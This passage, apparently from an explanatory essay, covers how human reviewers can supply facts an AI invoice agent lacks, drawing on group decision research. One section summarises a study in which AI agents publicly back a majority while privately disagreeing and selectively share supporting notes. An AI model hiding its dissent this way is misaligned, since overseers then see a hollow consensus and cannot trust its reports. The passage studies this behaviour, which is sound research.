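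If the same 15% applied to a clerk who spends three minutes on each of 40 invoices a day, judging first would add 18 minutes of work, while having a second person review every invoice would add two hours.

Those figures depend on reviewers taking the first step seriously. Someone who finds it tedious can type any amount to see the model's answer, and the log will still record it as an independent judgment. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so some resistance is likely. They suggest using such designs only in the few cases where doing so would probably improve the decision. A company could require reviewers to judge first on large payments and on a random tenth of the rest.

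## Asking reviewers for the facts the model lacks

A reviewer who records a verdict before seeing the model's answer may still forget the phone call about the broken chairs. A reviewer who writes "$2,530" has caught the swapped digits, but may then defend a figure that pays for nine useless chairs. The company could instead ask the reviewer directly for the missing fact and pass it to the model. Research on groups suggests that well-aimed questions bring out more facts, but that people often decide no better after hearing those facts.

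### From the phone call to a second answer

| Step | In the invoice example | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the model received | Invoice, purchase order, bank details, and a delivery record showing 26 chairs in good order | Tested with a forecasting algorithm |
| 2. Ask what is missing, before any verdict | "The warehouse manager phoned this morning. Nine chairs arrived broken, and we are disputing the delivery." | Tested in groups, proposed for a lone reviewer |
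| 3. Add the fact and run the model again | The agent gets the same documents plus the reviewer's note | Proposed |
| 4. Compare the two answers | $2,800 without the note, $1,945 with it | Proposed |

The software should build the list from its own record of the files it sent, because a trace can leave things out. Such a list provides feature transparency, which reduced error in Balakrishnan and colleagues' forecasting experiment. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's groups solved far more hidden profiles when they exchanged facts before preferences, which supports asking early. Writing the facts down may also help, as *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found for people working alone on hidden profiles.

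The reviewer's note should give the fact without the verdict, because the model's answer may shift towards a verdict it is shown, as in Everett and colleagues' trial. An agent that reads "pay $1,675" might repeat the figure without working anything out.

Suppose the agent accepts the note and takes nine chairs off its original total:

$2,800 − 9 × $95 = $1,945

The phone call has lowered the agent's answer by $855, from $2,800 to $1,945, but the company owes $1,675. The remaining $270 error comes from the supplier's swapped digits, which the agent has copied again, so someone still has to check the sum. If the second answer were still $2,800, the agent would have ignored the note or considered it irrelevant, and the reviewer should hold the payment.

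Models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the company should also run the agent a second time without the note. If that answer changes too, the phone call may not be the cause.

The main appeal of the third step is that the reviewer no longer has to combine the fact with the model's view, which people tend to do by averaging. A model may do this better than the reviewer when the fact concerns something with a price, such as broken chairs, but it may do no better with a remark that the supplier's new manager seemed evasive.

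### Telling people who knows what

Stasser et al. (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave three-person groups a murder mystery in which each member had only some of the important clues. Groups that were told which member had extra information about each suspect mentioned more of the private clues and were more likely to pick the right suspect. Telling members individually that they would get more information about a particular suspect had no such benefit.

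The other members seem to need to know who the expert is. In an experiment described on Social Science Space, groups discussed private information much more thoroughly when a majority of members knew this than when half or fewer did.

Training that tells reviewers "you may know things the model doesn't" resembles the individual warning that failed. The company could also use the agent's instructions to tell it what the reviewer is likely to know, such as that the finance department hears about damage before anyone updates the delivery record. The agent could then ask about damage whenever it handles a delivery. This is a proposal, and a reviewer working alone may respond differently from a group.

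Dividing the work between reviewer and model may already help a little. According to the National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?*, groups may focus more on unique information when some members advise and another decides. A reviewer who supplies a missing fact briefly advises the model, then returns to deciding.

### Real and assigned disagreement

Groups also use more of their private facts when members disagree from the start. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment in which three-person groups chose among three candidates for a professorship. They found the best one 50% of the time when every member began with a different favourite, 5% of the time when one member disagreed with the other two, and never when all three agreed on a wrong candidate.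 But with only three candidates, a fully divided group always included someone who already favoured the best one, which might explain why these groups did better.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) solved this problem in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* by adding a fourth candidate. Their groups of three were choosing an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each member's sheet listed three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The researchers asked all participants for their first choice and used the answers to form the groups.

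| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 100% (19 of 19) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody initially favoured the best candidate, although the difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant. Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed from the start made its choice without mentioning any facts. Groups that talked longer brought up more facts about the best candidate, including groups where nobody had favoured him.

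Organisations can't always find people who disagree, so some assign people to do it. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested a version of this with 28 three-person groups, which each made four decisions. In half the groups, each member argued for one option for three minutes, then switched to another, until everyone had argued for all three. These groups mentioned 44% of their private facts, compared with 38% in ordinary discussions. Their share rose with practice, from 37% in the first task to 49% in the fourth.

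However, their decisions were not significantly better. Across the three hidden-profile tasks, groups of both kinds found the best option only 7% of the time. When at least two members initially preferred the same option, the group chose it in 91% of cases. With 14 groups of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

These experiments didn't compare real and assigned disagreement directly, and their tasks differed. In about three quarters of Greitemeyer and colleagues' hidden-profile cases, all three members began with the same wrong preference, so an advocate usually had to overcome a unanimous preference. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that decisions did depend on how many private facts a group discussed. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that members of those groups started with evenly balanced information. Facts may therefore help most before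 anyone has a strong preference, which is a reason to ask the reviewer for them early.

Assigned disagreement is still likely to help less than real disagreement. An advocate who privately agrees with everyone else can drop the argument when the role ends, while people who really disagree have to settle the matter. Playing a role also doesn't stop people from discounting facts that contradict their first choice, and Greitemeyer and colleagues suspect this happened in their groups.

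A real dissenter may also know something the others don't. The finance reviewer objects to paying $2,800 because of the phone call. A second model told to argue against every payment would have the same documents as the first. It might find the swapped digits, but it could only speculate about damage.

Assigned opposition could still suit a lone reviewer better than a group. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that earlier studies found it helped people working alone and groups whose members all had the same information. It may help people use what they already know. The finance reviewer already knows about the chairs, so a routine question such as "Is there any reason to withhold part of this payment?" might be enough.

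### Language models that draw facts out

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) gave 281 groups of five ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and every member's fact sheet favoured the same wrong city. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator. It knew none of the facts, but every 90 seconds it sent a message to encourage people to contribute or to keep track of the pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a single message at the start asking them to share what they knew, or no help.

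| Help | Extra facts mentioned | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by adding up the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 1.3 (not significant) | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 (not significant) | 30% | 47% |
| Language model | 2.9 | 23% | 63% |

The last column gives each city one point for every good fact that came up and takes one away for every bad fact.

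The language model got more facts out of people, probably because it asked more directly. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. All five members contributed something new in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups without help.

But more sharing did not lead to better decisions. The drop from 31% to 23% could easily be chance, and with 70 groups of each kind, a true improvement of more than about seven points is unlikely. Most of the failure came after people had shared their facts. In the groups with the language model, simply adding up the shared facts would have identified the best city 63% of the time, but the members picked it 23% of the time. Their choices depended more on facts about the city they had all liked at first than on facts about the best one.

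The groups in Córdova and colleagues' study did make better decisions with a language model's help, so this kind of facilitation can work. Those groups had three members instead of five and worked on different tasks, but we can't tell which difference mattered.

The single message gives reason to doubt that a general prompt will be enough for the second step of the procedure. It told people that they might have different information and should share it, much as a box marked "Anything to add?" would on an approval screen. A question about the case, such as "Has anyone reported damage, missing items or a dispute about this delivery?", seems more promising. The agent could write such questions by listing the assumptions behind its answer, for example that all 26 chairs are usable.

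Software could also try to identify who needs to hear which fact. Westby and Riedl simulated this with the chats from their art theft experiment. For each player, a program used the messages to estimate which suspects that player and their teammates believed to be guilty. It then forwarded to each teammate the message that would bring the two sets of beliefs closest together. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 82.1%. Forwarding a random message raised it to 79.0%, so choosing the message added about three points.

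These messages went to simulated players, and real people might have ignored them. Also, the program could forward only what somebody had already typed, so it would not have helped with the phone call.

### AI agents that keep their disagreement to themselves

Some companies may have several AI agents discuss a case before a person reviews the result. If the agents hide their disagreements, the reviewer sees a consensus that means very little. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with teams of five agents choosing between two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and each agent had private notes. In each of three rounds, each agent publicly named a candidate and could share one note. The researchers also asked each agent for an answer that the others wouldn't see.

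They counted dissent as withheld when an agent's private answer differed from the majority's but the agent publicly backed the majority. Let c be how often this happens when an agent disagrees. Let a be how often an agent that has just withheld its dissent also gives the majority's answer in private. Finally, let γ be the net rate at which agents who see disagreement move from the wrong answer to the right one. In the paper's mathematical model, a small correct minority grows only when

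(1 − c) × γ > c × a

or, equivalently, when c is below γ ÷ (γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55. The correct minority can then win the others over only if agents voice at least 45% of their disagreements.

The experimental results broadly fit the model. The further a team's withholding rose above its threshold, the less the team gained from discussion compared with a simple vote. This pattern also appeared on two of three other problem sets. Agents withheld less and gained more when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. Reasoning models had a different weakness, tending to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer.

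These findings are about software agents and may not carry over to people. The agents gave their private answers in reply to a separate prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that these answers show what a model believes. The agents also used a rigid format and had only three rounds. An employee who keeps quiet may be tired, polite or afraid of a manager, and one sentence of instructions may not change that. The experiment gives good reason to tell agents to voice disagreement, but it is weak evidence that the same instruction would work on staff.

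### How asking for facts can fail

Reviewers may not realise that the model lacks a fact they know. Greitemeyer and colleagues observe that hardly anyone knows before a discussion which information the others have. A list of file names may not solve this, because a reviewer who sees "delivery record" could assume that it mentions the damage. Showing the entry itself, "26 chairs received in good order", makes the gap much easier to see. Reviewers may also add facts the model already has, such as the supplier's good record, and the model could then count the same evidence twice. Since most invoices have no missing facts, reviewers may get into the habit of typing "none".

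Some knowledge is hard to put into words. An experienced clerk may feel that an invoice looks wrong without being able to say why, perhaps because the wording differs slightly from the supplier's usual style. A form that accepts only definite facts would not record this hunch. A reviewer of a sales forecast can suggest the size of an adjustment without explaining it. A form for reviewing payments could offer the option "hold, but I can't say why" and send the case to a colleague. Passing the hunch to the model seems less useful, because it gives the model nothing to check and might lead it to invent a reason.

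The reviewer may also be wrong. Suppose the warehouse manager said "nine" and the reviewer heard "nineteen". Even with the supplier's total corrected, the agent would propose paying for seven chairs and the delivery, or $725, which is $950 too little. The agent couldn't detect the mistake from its files, because the delivery record contradicts both the true report and the false one. If it rejected every note that contradicted its files, it would reject the true report too. The groups in Lightle and colleagues' study had the same problem with false memories.

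Some false information is deliberate. A fraudster might phone to say that the supplier has a new bank account, and the reviewer might pass this on in good faith. The note should therefore record who reported the fact and when, and the agent should treat it as unconfirmed. Comparing the two answers can help the company decide which notes to verify. In the invoice example, $855 depends on the phone call, so it is worth ringing the warehouse back. A note that leaves the amount unchanged usually isn't worth checking. A new bank account is an exception, because if the note is false, the whole payment goes to the wrong person.
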